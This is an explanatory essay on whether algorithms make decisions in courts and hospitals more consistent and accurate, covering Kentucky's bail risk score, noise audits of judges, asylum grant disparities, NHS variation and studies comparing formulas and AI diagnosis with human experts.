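# Algorithms, consistency and human judgement in courts and hospitals

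## What does it mean to standardise a decision with an algorithm?

Standardising a decision means making similar cases receive similar decisions, no matter who decides them or where. Courts and hospitals in many countries use algorithms to help make decisions about people. An algorithm here is a fixed procedure, from a paper checklist to a large computer model, that turns facts about a case into a score, a suggested action or a final answer. Judges consult these tools when they set bail and pass sentence. Clinicians use them to read scans, estimate which patients are in danger and rank people waiting for a transplant. Those who introduce the tools hope for speed and accuracy, and very often for consistency too.

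Bail decisions in western Kentucky show how much outcomes can vary between neighbouring counties. Soon after an arrest, an American judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial or must first post a sum of money, known as money bail. In 2018, defendants went home without posting money in 5% of cases in McCracken County and 51% in Marshall County, next door. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, which uses data from the state courts, lists similar gaps between other neighbouring counties. These are raw rates, so differences in defendants' charges and criminal records may explain some of the variation. Still, it is hard to believe that two people with the same charge and record, one in each county, had the same chance of going home.

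Suppose two people arrive at different English hospitals with the same stroke symptoms and the same faint blockage on the scan. At one, software marks the blockage and a specialist acts on it within the hour, while at the other a tired junior doctor reads the scan alone and misses it.

A jurisdiction is an area or court system in which one set of legal authorities makes the decisions. Kentucky is a jurisdiction, and its local courts are smaller jurisdictions within it. The two imagined hospitals belong to different NHS hospital trusts, which are organisations in England's National Health Service that each run one or more hospitals. Trusts make many of their own choices about care and equipment, so two trusts twenty miles apart may well own different software.

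Judges and doctors both have discretion, meaning they can choose among permitted outcomes. Territorial inequality occurs when people are treated differently because of where they live or stand trial, rather than because of their cases. Unwarranted variation is a wider term for any difference in decisions that the needs, preferences or facts of the cases do not explain, including a difference between two doctors on the same corridor. Much variation is warranted, since a patient who would rather live with a bad knee than have surgery should get different treatment from one who wants the operation.

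Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, and bias is a tendency to err in one direction on average. Suppose the right bail for a certain defendant were $1,000, and three judges who read the file set $500, $1,500 and $2,500. Their average is $1,500, so their bias is $500 upwards, and the spread of their figures around that average is noise. A formula that set bail at $1,500 for everyone would remove the noise but keep the bias and apply it in every courtroom. A tool can therefore make decisions consistent without making them correct.

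### Four ways to bring an algorithm into a decision

How far a tool can standardise a decision depends on how much of the decision people hand over to it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) distinguishes four arrangements, from least to most reliant on the algorithm.

At one end, the decision-maker gets no algorithmic information. Kentucky's judges worked this way until 1976, when the state began to score defendants, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). A psychiatrist who uses an interview and the case notes to decide whether to admit a patient also works this way.

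An algorithm may also give the decision-maker only a prediction, usually a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is, based on listed facts. When a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting, the judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that rated him "high risk" on every scale. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 on the grounds that the score was one piece of information among many, as The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* recounts. In mental health care, McKay notes, algorithms estimate how likely patients are to harm themselves or others, and clinicians can use the estimate when deciding whether to admit them.

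A prediction may also come with a recommended action, such as release without money bail. Kentucky's judges have received such recommendations since June 2011. The mental health tool would also make recommendations if its designers added advice to hospitalise anyone above a certain score. Some American health systems use software that recommends patients for programmes of extra care. When researchers found racial bias in one such product in 2019, the company said, in a reply that Albright quotes, that its recommendation was "just one of many data elements". That may be true, but how much the recommendation matters is in dispute, since it can influence a decision without determining it.

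In the most standardised decisions, a rule determines the outcome. Kentucky also has a partial example of this. Under a protocol described on the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page, court staff can, without contacting a judge, release certain low- to moderate-risk people who meet set criteria and are charged with a nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanour or one of some lesser felonies. The protocol only automates release; anyone who doesn't meet the criteria goes before a judge as usual. The nearest hospital counterpart is liver allocation, where a formula ranks waiting patients.

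What an algorithm standardises depends on how it is used. A prediction alone gives every judge the same piece of information, which they may weigh as differently as they weigh everything else. A recommendation also gives them a shared starting point, which a judge must depart from to decide differently. Only a rule makes the outcome uniform. People discussing "the algorithm" in courts or hospitals often fail to distinguish these uses, and Albright criticises much of the research for the same reason.

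### Kentucky's bail score, worked through

Kentucky illustrates the difference well because in 2011 the state added a recommendation without changing the prediction. From 18 March 2011 to the end of June 2013, the state's pretrial officers used one fixed version of the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. State staff had built it from past Kentucky cases using regression, a statistical method that estimated how much each fact added to the chance of a new arrest or a missed court date before trial. An officer interviewed the defendant in jail, filled in a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions and added up the points. The right-hand column of the table follows one invented defendant.

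| Question | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and twelve months in the area? | 2 if no | 0 |
| Verified means of support? | 1 if no | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 if yes | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 if yes | 7 |
| Warrant for failure to appear, or a past failure on a felony or misdemeanour? | 2 if yes | 2 |
| Past failure to appear on a criminal traffic violation? | 1 if yes | 0 |
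| Past misdemeanour convictions? | 2 if yes | 2 |
| Past felony convictions? | 1 if yes | 0 |
| Past convictions for violent crime? | 1 if yes | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 if yes | 2 |
| Past conviction for felony escape? | 3 if yes | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 if yes | 0 |
| Total | 24 at most | 13 |

Officers classed totals of 0 to 5 as "low" risk, 6 to 13 as "moderate" and 14 to 24 as "high". The defendant in the table has 13 points, the highest "moderate" total, and the recommendation under the law that took effect on 8 June 2011 is release without money bail. One old felony conviction would raise the same person's total to 14, which is "high", and the law contains no recommendation for that level.

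All 120 counties used the same questions, weights and cut-offs, but the inputs were less clear-cut. An officer could answer yes to the address question only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's own phone, confirmed the address and the twelve months. If only four pick up, our defendant scores 15 and becomes "high" risk with no change in conduct or record. A drug history meant three or more drug or alcohol convictions in the past five years, so the same misdemeanours could earn points under two questions.

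The weights were also choices. Until 17 March 2011, officers used an older version with one more question, in which a pending case added 5 points instead of 7 and "high" began at 13. A defendant with a pending case, no verified address, past misdemeanours, one felony conviction, a drug history and no other points would score 10 ("moderate") on the old version and 14 ("high") on the new one. On any given day, officers applied the same formula to everyone in Kentucky, but the same record could get a different rating after the change.

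The judge still had much to decide. The officer telephoned within 24 hours of booking and described the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The judge heard only the level, not the points, so a 6 and a 13 sounded the same while a 13 and a 14 sounded quite different. Levels also don't come with probabilities. On the five-level scale used in federal courts, fewer than 20% of people in the top group face a new charge before trial, according to The Appeal, which is probably far below what most listeners would guess from the label. The judge could choose whether to demand money from a "high" defendant, and how much.

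For everyone else, the judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason. Albright found that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. The wording of the law seems stricter. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall" release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and for moderate risk it must also consider conditions such as electronic monitoring or drug testing. But this duty depends on the defendant's risk, which the court itself determines. After a later amendment, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Section 431.066* requires the judge to consider the risk assessment along with other listed factors, so a person still makes the final decision. Albright treats the 2011 provision as a recommendation, which is how it worked in practice.

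The cut-off at 14 deserves more attention than the arithmetic behind it, because the regression only ranks defendants by risk, and legislators had to decide how much risk was too much. Before the law changed, about 90% of cases scored low or moderate, yet judges released defendants without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that legislators would have applied the recommendation only to scores below 4 if they had wanted to match existing practice. They set the cut-off far higher because they wanted fewer people in jail. A legislature that wanted more people in jail could have used the same twelve questions and set it at 2. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 30–40% among cases near the cut-off.

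Many hospital decisions divide a fixed supply. An allocation formula for donated livers, for example, can change who receives one but not how many people do. Judges can release as many defendants as they like, so a bail tool may make bail decisions across a whole state more lenient or harsher as well as more consistent. Anyone assessing whether a score has standardised decisions has to separate its effect on consistency from its effect on overall leniency.

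### Two positions

Advocates say that algorithms reduce subjectivity and territorial inequality, so the outcome should depend less on which judge or doctor a person gets and less on the county or hospital trust. The American Constitution Society (2018), a liberal legal organisation, described the hope that American risk scores "will standardize decisions" about detention and sentencing, and warned that the effect depends on how judges use them. Supporters add that researchers can find, study and correct bias in a formula in ways they cannot with bias in a judge's head. These arguments rest on an old legal ideal, the rule of law rather than of persons, in which the law settles a case even against the judge's inclination. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, asked whether this ideal is possible and proposed as a test whether someone could program a computer to do the judge's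 job.

The opposing position is that tools meant to help people decide end up making the decisions. This is called displacement, the shift of actual decision power from people to a tool or its designers, regardless of who formally decides. It can happen without any change in the law. People may accept the machine's output with too little checking (automation bias), or they may lose an ability, or never acquire it, because the tool does the work (deskilling). They may also defer to the tool because they fear blame. Albright quotes a school therapist who asked, if a score marks someone as dangerous, "you're just going to let them go?" In Kentucky the power would go to the elected legislators who set the cutoff at 14, which some people will find less alarming than a transfer to a software company, or even welcome.

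In 1976, the year Kentucky began to score defendants, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published the classic statement of this worry, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, and he was concerned when users thought it was intelligent. The book distinguishes calculation from judgement. It describes a computer's decision as "a logical process which could have only one outcome" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*), which is what an advocate of consistency wants from a bail score. Just Tech's short guide to the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that deciding can be programmed, whereas choosing comes from judgement and takes in emotions and other non-numerical factors.

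Weizenbaum wrote that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and sometimes correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In a 1972 article quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he also warned that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", and that nobody would have a basis for challenging it. Loomis made a similar complaint about COMPAS, whose maker kept its workings secret. The Wisconsin court thought it enough that he could dispute the facts used to produce the score and offer evidence that the score was wrong about him.

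Whether an algorithm displaces human judgement is a factual question, which researchers can study by counting overrides or by testing doctors after the software is switched off. Weizenbaum's objection would hold even if the machine performed perfectly. By his account, the computer scientist John McCarthy saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient and the surgeon lose by it.

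## How much does the outcome depend on the place and the person deciding?

The gap in bail rates between Kentucky's McCracken and Marshall counties could come from the judges or from the defendants. The cleanest way to tell such causes apart is random assignment. If a clerk assigns cases at random among the judges in one building, each judge will get much the same mixture of strong and weak cases over hundreds of them, so a large, lasting gap between two judges' rates must come from the judges. Nobody assigns defendants or patients to towns at random, so this method works far better for comparing decision-makers than for comparing places.

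To compare places, researchers usually have to adjust for differences between the cases. They record what they can, such as the charge and criminal record or the patient's age and illness, and estimate how each place would treat the same typical person. They can't adjust for differences missing from the records, so if one hospital's patients are sicker in some way that nobody wrote down, the effect will look as if the hospital caused it.

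Researchers can also give many people the same file. In 1974, about 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont read 20 real case reports, with the names changed, and wrote down the sentences they would impose. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, report that sentences in the first case ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years in prison plus a $65,000 fine. Differences in the facts cannot explain this spread, because every judge read the same report. But the judges never saw the defendants, and the sentences were not carried out.

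The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this kind of exercise a noise audit and recommended it to any organisation whose staff are supposed to be interchangeable. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* describes an audit at an insurance company where executives expected their underwriters' figures for the same case to vary by about 10%, but the audit found that they varied by about 55%. An audit can be done without knowing the right answer, because it measures only how much people differ from each other.

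### Three judges, three cases

Where the right answer is known, a short equation connects noise and bias to the total error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between each decision and the right answer. Suppose three judges each sentence the same three offenders, and we somehow know the right sentences. All figures are years in prison.

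| | Theft | Burglary | Robbery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge C | 4 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Average of the judges | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Right sentence | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The judges' average is one year too harsh in every case, so the bias and its square are both 1. The noise comes from the gaps between each sentence and the judges' average for that case. Judge C's 14 years for the robbery, for example, is 4 above the average of 10. The squares of the nine gaps average 4. Adding the squared bias gives a mean squared error of 5, the same as squaring and averaging the nine errors directly. A rule that imposed the average sentence in each case would cut the error from 5 to 1.

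In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide noise into types, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises. One type, level noise, is variation in how severe people are on average. Judge C's sentences average 8 years and the other two judges' average 5 each, so the overall average is 6. The squared differences from that average are 4, 1 and 1, which average 2, so level noise makes up half of the total of 4.

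Pattern noise, variation in how people react to particular cases, makes up the other half. Judge A gives the thief 4 years and the burglar 3, while Judge B gives the thief 1 and the burglar 6. The two judges have the same average, so comparing only averages would not show this difference.

A person can also judge the same case differently at different times, as when a radiologist reaches a different reading of the same mammogram on another day. This is called occasion noise. Each judge in the table sentenced each offender only once, so any occasion noise is mixed in with the pattern noise.

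Among real judges, pattern noise seems to be about as large as level noise. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed the sentences that 208 federal judges gave in 16 invented cases. The facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variance in prison time, and the judges' general severity (level noise) for 21%. Judges' differing reactions to particular facts (pattern noise), such as whether the crime was fraud or bank robbery, accounted for another 22.8%. Partridge and Eldridge likewise found very few judges who were consistently harsh or consistently lenient. Studies that compare only judges' average rates therefore miss much of the noise.

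### Bail magistrates in Houston

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, used to set bail almost by rule. A written schedule started at $500 for a misdemeanour and rose in $500 steps according to the charge and the person's record. Magistrates, the junior judges who hold bail hearings, nearly always followed it, in hearings of a minute or two. The system was consistent, and it kept large numbers of poor people in jail. Under a 2019 court settlement, the county now releases most misdemeanour defendants automatically. In the more serious cases, including domestic violence and repeat drink-driving, magistrates can choose between a personal bond, which requires no money in advance, and a secured bond, which does.

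Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined 22,361 of these decisions by 21 magistrates to see whether a small formula could reproduce each magistrate's choices. Each formula was a decision tree that reached a prediction after at most five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant was 24 or younger or whether a court had revoked bond before.

For each magistrate, the researchers generated every tree that performed within 1% of the best one. They set aside the cases that all of those trees got wrong, about 18% of the total. They read the paperwork for 100 of these and found an explanation every time. Sometimes an official had ticked two boxes on a form, or the magistrate knew about a charge in another county. In other cases the magistrate had heard details that the database lacked, such as how violent an assault was. They then fitted one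 tree per magistrate to the remaining cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions.

This overstates how closely the magistrates follow a formula, because the researchers had already removed the cases that no good tree could predict. With those cases included, the best trees' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%, depending on the magistrate. If we count the removed cases as misses, an 85% match falls to roughly 70% of all decisions. Some of the removed cases show discretion working as intended. For example, two family assaults looked alike in the data, but one was much more brutal, and only the defendant in the less brutal case got a personal bond.

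The magistrates' formulas differ. Age was an important predictor for all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants was for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the top 15 predictors for 12 of them. That is a good reason to examine those 12 more closely, but it doesn't prove that they weighed race, since race may be a proxy for something else in the records.

The researchers compared a defendant's case with two close matches, one before the same magistrate and one before a colleague, and repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. The same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but a colleague did so only about 55% of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing.

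That description is right only if the decisions are split evenly between the two outcomes. In the full data, magistrates granted 17.5% of defendants a personal bond, and two people who granted bonds at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. The sampling may have made the two outcomes equally common. Either way, the 21-point gap between the two figures is better evidence than either figure alone.

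Some of the most striking numbers in the paper are predictions. For example, the sets of trees for magistrates 4 and 7 predict different decisions in 305 of 326 cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger, faced a charge of assaulting a relative and had at most one earlier warrant. Only one magistrate actually decided each of these cases. The magistrates also saw different mixes of cases. A computer model could identify the magistrate from the facts of a case 12.7% of the time, against 4.8% for guessing. Part of the gap between colleagues probably comes from the defendants they saw.

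### Asylum in the United States

Asylum cases come closer to a true lottery. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by asylum officers, who interview applicants first, and 140,000 by immigration judges, who hear the claims that officers turn down and those of people already facing removal. Clerks assign cases to officers at random, and the courts assign them to judges without regard to merit. Even so, some gaps in grant rates were too large for chance to plausibly explain. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. In one regional office, an officer granted none of 273 Chinese cases, while a colleague granted 68%.

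Some offices were much more consistent than others. The researchers counted the officers whose grant rates, for applicants from countries that produce many refugees, were more than 50% above or below their office's average. One office had 1 such officer out of 64, and another had 27 out of 53. The measure exaggerates the contrast, because the first office granted 62% of claims and the second 26%. An officer in the first office would have to grant more than 93% of claims to be counted as unusually generous, while 40% would be enough in the second.

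But two offices with almost the same average also differed sharply. One averaged 35% and had 6% of its officers outside the band, while the other averaged 38% and had 35% outside it. The researchers suggest that training and supervisors' reviews could explain why the most consistent offices varied so little. If so, those offices became consistent without an algorithm.

Differences between places are harder to interpret because the applicants may differ too. One regional office granted asylum to 72% of Chinese applicants and another to 15%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues doubt that more false claims in the second region could explain a fivefold gap.

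*Asylum* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, estimates how much the same typical applicant's chances of winning asylum would vary between courts and between judges, after controlling for factors such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependants. For people who had applied on their own initiative, the chances varied by 29 percentage points between courts and 47 between judges. For people who asked for asylum only once they were before an immigration judge, the ranges were 38 and 57 points. The range may be wider between judges partly because there are more of them, and larger groups tend to have more extreme members. GAO could not adjust for the strength of each claim, because the courts' database does not record it.

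The range was just as wide much more recently. In San Francisco, one judge granted 4.8% of asylum claims and another 97.1% over the six years to August 2025, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by TRAC, a research group that publishes court data. These are raw rates, and judges' caseloads can differ, for instance in how many applicants are in detention.

TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges were denying 94% of asylum claims by June 2026. The Trump administration had dismissed many judges and hired others, but the judges who stayed also grew stricter. Of the 130 who decided cases throughout 2021–2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average.

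When only 5.5% of applicants win, few judges can still be granting most of their cases, so an applicant's chances presumably now depend less on the judge. Determining whether the decisions are also more accurate would require knowing how many of the claims deserved to succeed, which a noise audit does not measure.

### From Vermont tonsils to English waiting lists

In medicine, this research began in Vermont. *Small area variations in health care delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973) compared neighbouring communities using data on the state's whole population. Counting treatments per resident rather than per patient matters because it includes people who weren't treated, such as children who kept their tonsils. Wennberg and Gittelsohn found wide differences in spending and the use of services, and took the differences in use as a sign that nobody was sure how well many services worked.

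Children in Morrisville, Vermont, were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury, according to Kent Stater's guest column *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*. Vermont's population was so uniform that the doctors seemed a likelier cause of the difference than the children. Wennberg later compared communities in Maine, where tonsil removal cost 85 cents per resident in some places and $4.55 in others. He estimated that it would cost under $200 million nationally at the low rate and nearly $1 billion at the high rate, as Dartmouth Medicine recounts. These comparisons don't show which town had the right rate. Wennberg's 1973 paper concluded that too much care was as real a possibility as too little.

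English hospitals still differ more than chance would explain. In NHS England's *Integrated performance report* (2026), 52.5% of trusts had readmission rates significantly below the national average in 2024/25. Chance alone would produce only a few per cent. However, a small difference can be statistically significant at a large trust, and differences in how sick patients are may explain some of the variation.

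Cancer waiting times vary widely between NHS trusts. The NHS aims for 85% of patients to start treatment within 62 days of referral. Across England, 69.1% did in 2025, and only 3 of 119 trusts met the target, according to The Independent's *NHS trusts in England failing to meet crucial cancer treatment target* (2026). At the lowest-performing trust, the share was 45.4%. Calderdale and Huddersfield had the highest share, 89.2%, according to Particle News' *New data shows nearly all NHS trusts miss 62-day cancer treatment target*.

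This is a large geographical inequality, but little of it comes from doctors reaching different decisions about the same patients, as in the example of the three judges. Differences between trusts in staff, scanners, operating theatres and the mix of cancers probably matter more to waiting times, and software that made every doctor agree would not change any of these.

Some differences between areas of England are deliberate. Integrated care boards plan and pay for NHS care in each area, and 17 of the 36 make patients wait at least 12 to 16 weeks for certain operations, including hip, knee and cataract surgery. Dean (2026), in *Half of ICBs delaying patient care by imposing ‘minimum waiting times’*, describes this as a way of managing tight budgets. Two people with equally bad knees can therefore wait different lengths of time depending on where they live.

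### When should places differ?

When Kahneman called noise *unwanted*, he was thinking of organisations that want their members to make consistent judgements. He said nobody wants all film critics to agree. So people who accept the same measurements may still disagree about how much of the variation is a problem.

Differences in treatment rates between areas are usually defended as a response to local need. An area with more old people, for example, should replace more hips. In November 2025, a member of parliament asked whether the government had assessed why intervention rates differ between trusts. The health minister replied that it had made no specific assessment, adding that local bodies plan for their own populations and that rates vary with local factors (Smyth, 2025, *NHS Trusts*). Local factors may explain the differences, but this remains an assumption until it is checked.

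The King's Fund, a health think tank, found widespread variation in surgery rates even after adjusting for age and sex, according to HSJ, a magazine for health managers. It also found that poorer patients were less likely to get hip and knee replacements, which differences in need are unlikely to explain. Differences in the cases cannot explain the gap between the two Miami judges, because they drew their cases from the same pool.

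Patients' preferences could justify some medical differences. But people with different preferences live in every town, so preferences should produce more variation within towns than between them. For preferences to explain the tonsil figures, parents in Morrisville would have had to want surgery ten times as often as parents in Middlebury. Preferences don't affect a minimum wait, which applies whatever the patient wants.

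Local democracy is a stronger argument for local differences, at least for American bail. Harris County's magistrates report to elected judges, and its voters may reasonably want a stricter policy than voters elsewhere. But that choice should push all the county's magistrates in the same direction, so it cannot justify differences that depend on who is on duty. Asylum is a matter of federal law, so voters in Atlanta and San Francisco have no claim to separate standards. England's care boards make local choices, but their members are appointed, so patients cannot vote them out.

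Differences in practice can also serve as experiments if someone compares the results. GIRFT, an NHS programme to reduce unwarranted variation, has done this for tonsil surgery. From 2016 its clinicians visited every ear, nose and throat service in England to review its data, and they later recommended sending more tonsil patients home on the day of surgery. Emergency readmissions among children stayed low. This justifies differences only temporarily, because once hospitals know which approach is better, they have less reason to continue using the others.

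Even unjustified variation may not be worth removing. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky responded to *Refugee Roulette* in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, warning against drastic remedies and arguing that some inconsistency has to be tolerated. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also reject quotas, and prefer better training and stronger appeals. A quota would be a poor remedy because Judges A and B, who have identical averages, would both meet it, yet one would still give the thief 4 years and the other 1.

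## Are algorithms more consistent and more accurate than the people they advise?

The usual argument for using algorithms in courts and hospitals is that a fixed formula gives the same output for the same facts, so it adds no noise of its own, and that it weighs those facts at least as well as an expert does. On this view, the formula should make the decision, or at least guide the person who makes it.

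The claim about noise is true almost by definition for a points table like Kentucky's, although officers may still disagree about what to enter. It is much less clearly true of language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots, which some people now propose using to assist judges. The claim about accuracy needs evidence, which researchers have been collecting since before the 1950s. Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if the formula predicts the outcome the decision-maker ought to care about.

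### Experts against formulas

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, made this a research question in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), where he compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the file, may interview the person, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a clerk puts the facts into a formula or looks them up in a table of past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as who would succeed in training, who would reoffend on parole and which patients would recover. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

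Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema this Friday, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You would obviously bet against the formula. A real case of this kind is the two family assaults in Houston, which looked alike in the database although one was far more brutal. But experts make such exceptions too often. An expert who departs from the formula only for good reasons will beat it, but one who also departs from it on hunches may well do worse.

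*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on how the researchers counted, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts did substantially better in 6–16%. The rest were roughly ties. The formulas kept their advantage regardless of the experts' experience or the kind of judgement involved. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though lawyers in court put great weight on seeing the person.

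The experts roughly matched the formulas in about half of the studies, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. But even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is the better choice if it is cheaper and treats everyone the same. Grove and Meehl (1996) attribute the few clear wins for experts to chance and to the experts having seen more information than the formula used.

A simple formula can do better than someone with years of training, partly because human judgements are noisy, meaning they vary even when the evidence is the same. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had read the personality test scores of 861 patients and rated each one as psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's own answers, not the true diagnosis. Most of these formulas were slightly more accurate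 than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no knowledge about patients that the clinicians lacked, and they kept the clinicians' good and bad habits, but they had the advantage of applying those habits the same way every time.

### Bail in New York City

Most of the older studies were small, and the experts in many of them knew that their answers would have no consequences. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used real decisions on a far larger scale. Their data covered arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, including about 758,000 defendants whom a judge had to release or hold. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released later missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, which gave the researchers a single outcome to predict.

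The researchers trained a program on the defendants' charges, criminal records and ages, but not their race. It combined many small decision trees, each of which corrected some of the errors left by the trees before it. They then tested it on defendants who were not in the training data. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the program ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court.

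Comparing the program with the judges across all cases is harder, because when the program recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done if released. The judge may also have jailed that person for a good reason that the records leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

The researchers partly avoided this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants roughly at random, so their cases are similar. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The program then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and hypothetically jails the 10 riskiest. If 7 of those 10 missed court, then 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the 80 released by the strict judge. The comparison uses only defendants whom the judges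 released, so the researchers don't have to guess whether jailed defendants would have missed court.

In the New York data, the most lenient fifth of judges released about 83% of defendants. The next most lenient fifth jailed more people and had a lower rate of missed court dates. Starting from the most lenient judges' cases, the program could match that lower rate while jailing only about half as many extra people. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the risk range, including many whom the program ranked as fairly safe, rather than only the next-riskiest defendants.

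This method can only simulate making a lenient judge stricter. To simulate a policy in which the program decided every case, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the program could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. In a group of 1,000 defendants, the largest reductions would mean roughly 84 people missing court instead of 112, or 153 people in jail instead of 264.

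These gains are large but are the less secure part of the study, because judges may be good at spotting danger that the records miss, in which case the jailed defendants were riskier than they looked on paper. When the researchers repeated the calculation on that assumption, the gains shrank but did not disappear. They also repeated Goldberg's exercise by building a model of the judges' own decisions, and it did better than the judges. So what judges learned in the courtroom beyond the files seems, on balance, to have added more noise than useful information to their decisions.

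The policy was only simulated, and no judge in the study received the program's advice. The headline gains assume that every judge would have followed it, so they don't show whether judges' overrides would have improved or worsened the results.

### Diagnosis from simulated cases

In medicine, the strongest recent evidence concerns a much more complicated kind of algorithm. Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs a language model as a panel of five imaginary doctors. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese technology column, describes their roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests per round. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, to stop the panel from settling too early. The fourth tracks the cost of tests, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

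In one test case, a patient with scurvy had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. The language model GPT-5, working without the panel, investigated nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test.

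The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Its 304 hardest cases came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO got 83% of them right, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

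An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the simulation. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and must request everything else, one step at a time, from a second language model, the "gatekeeper", which holds the full case. This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam, because choosing what to ask is a large part of diagnosis. Physicians in that version could not look anything up and averaged only 20%. Reference books may have helped the newer physicians reach 36%, so the size of the AI's lead depends partly on what the rules allow the humans to do.

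The human side was also weaker than a good hospital because, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, the physicians were not specialists working together on difficult cases. A hospital that admitted the patient with scurvy could have called in a neurologist and a dietitian. But many patients never get such a team, and a generalist with a reference book is close to what they do get.

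Simulated cases leave out much of medicine. The gatekeeper answers in clear prose, but a real patient may be confused, frightened or lying, and someone must first notice signs such as bruises. When a doctor in the 2025 version asked for a test that the real patient had never had, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result. The journal's puzzles also all have a definite answer that somebody thought worth publishing. None of them involves a healthy person who is just tired, so they can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in such a person. The emergency cases partly address this objection.

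The design of the simulator can affect the results too. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, studied the published transcripts of seven models on a different diagnostic test with 957 source cases. They point out that when a model stops asking questions depends on the simulator's replies and the limit on rounds as well as on the model, and that overall scores do not separate these causes.

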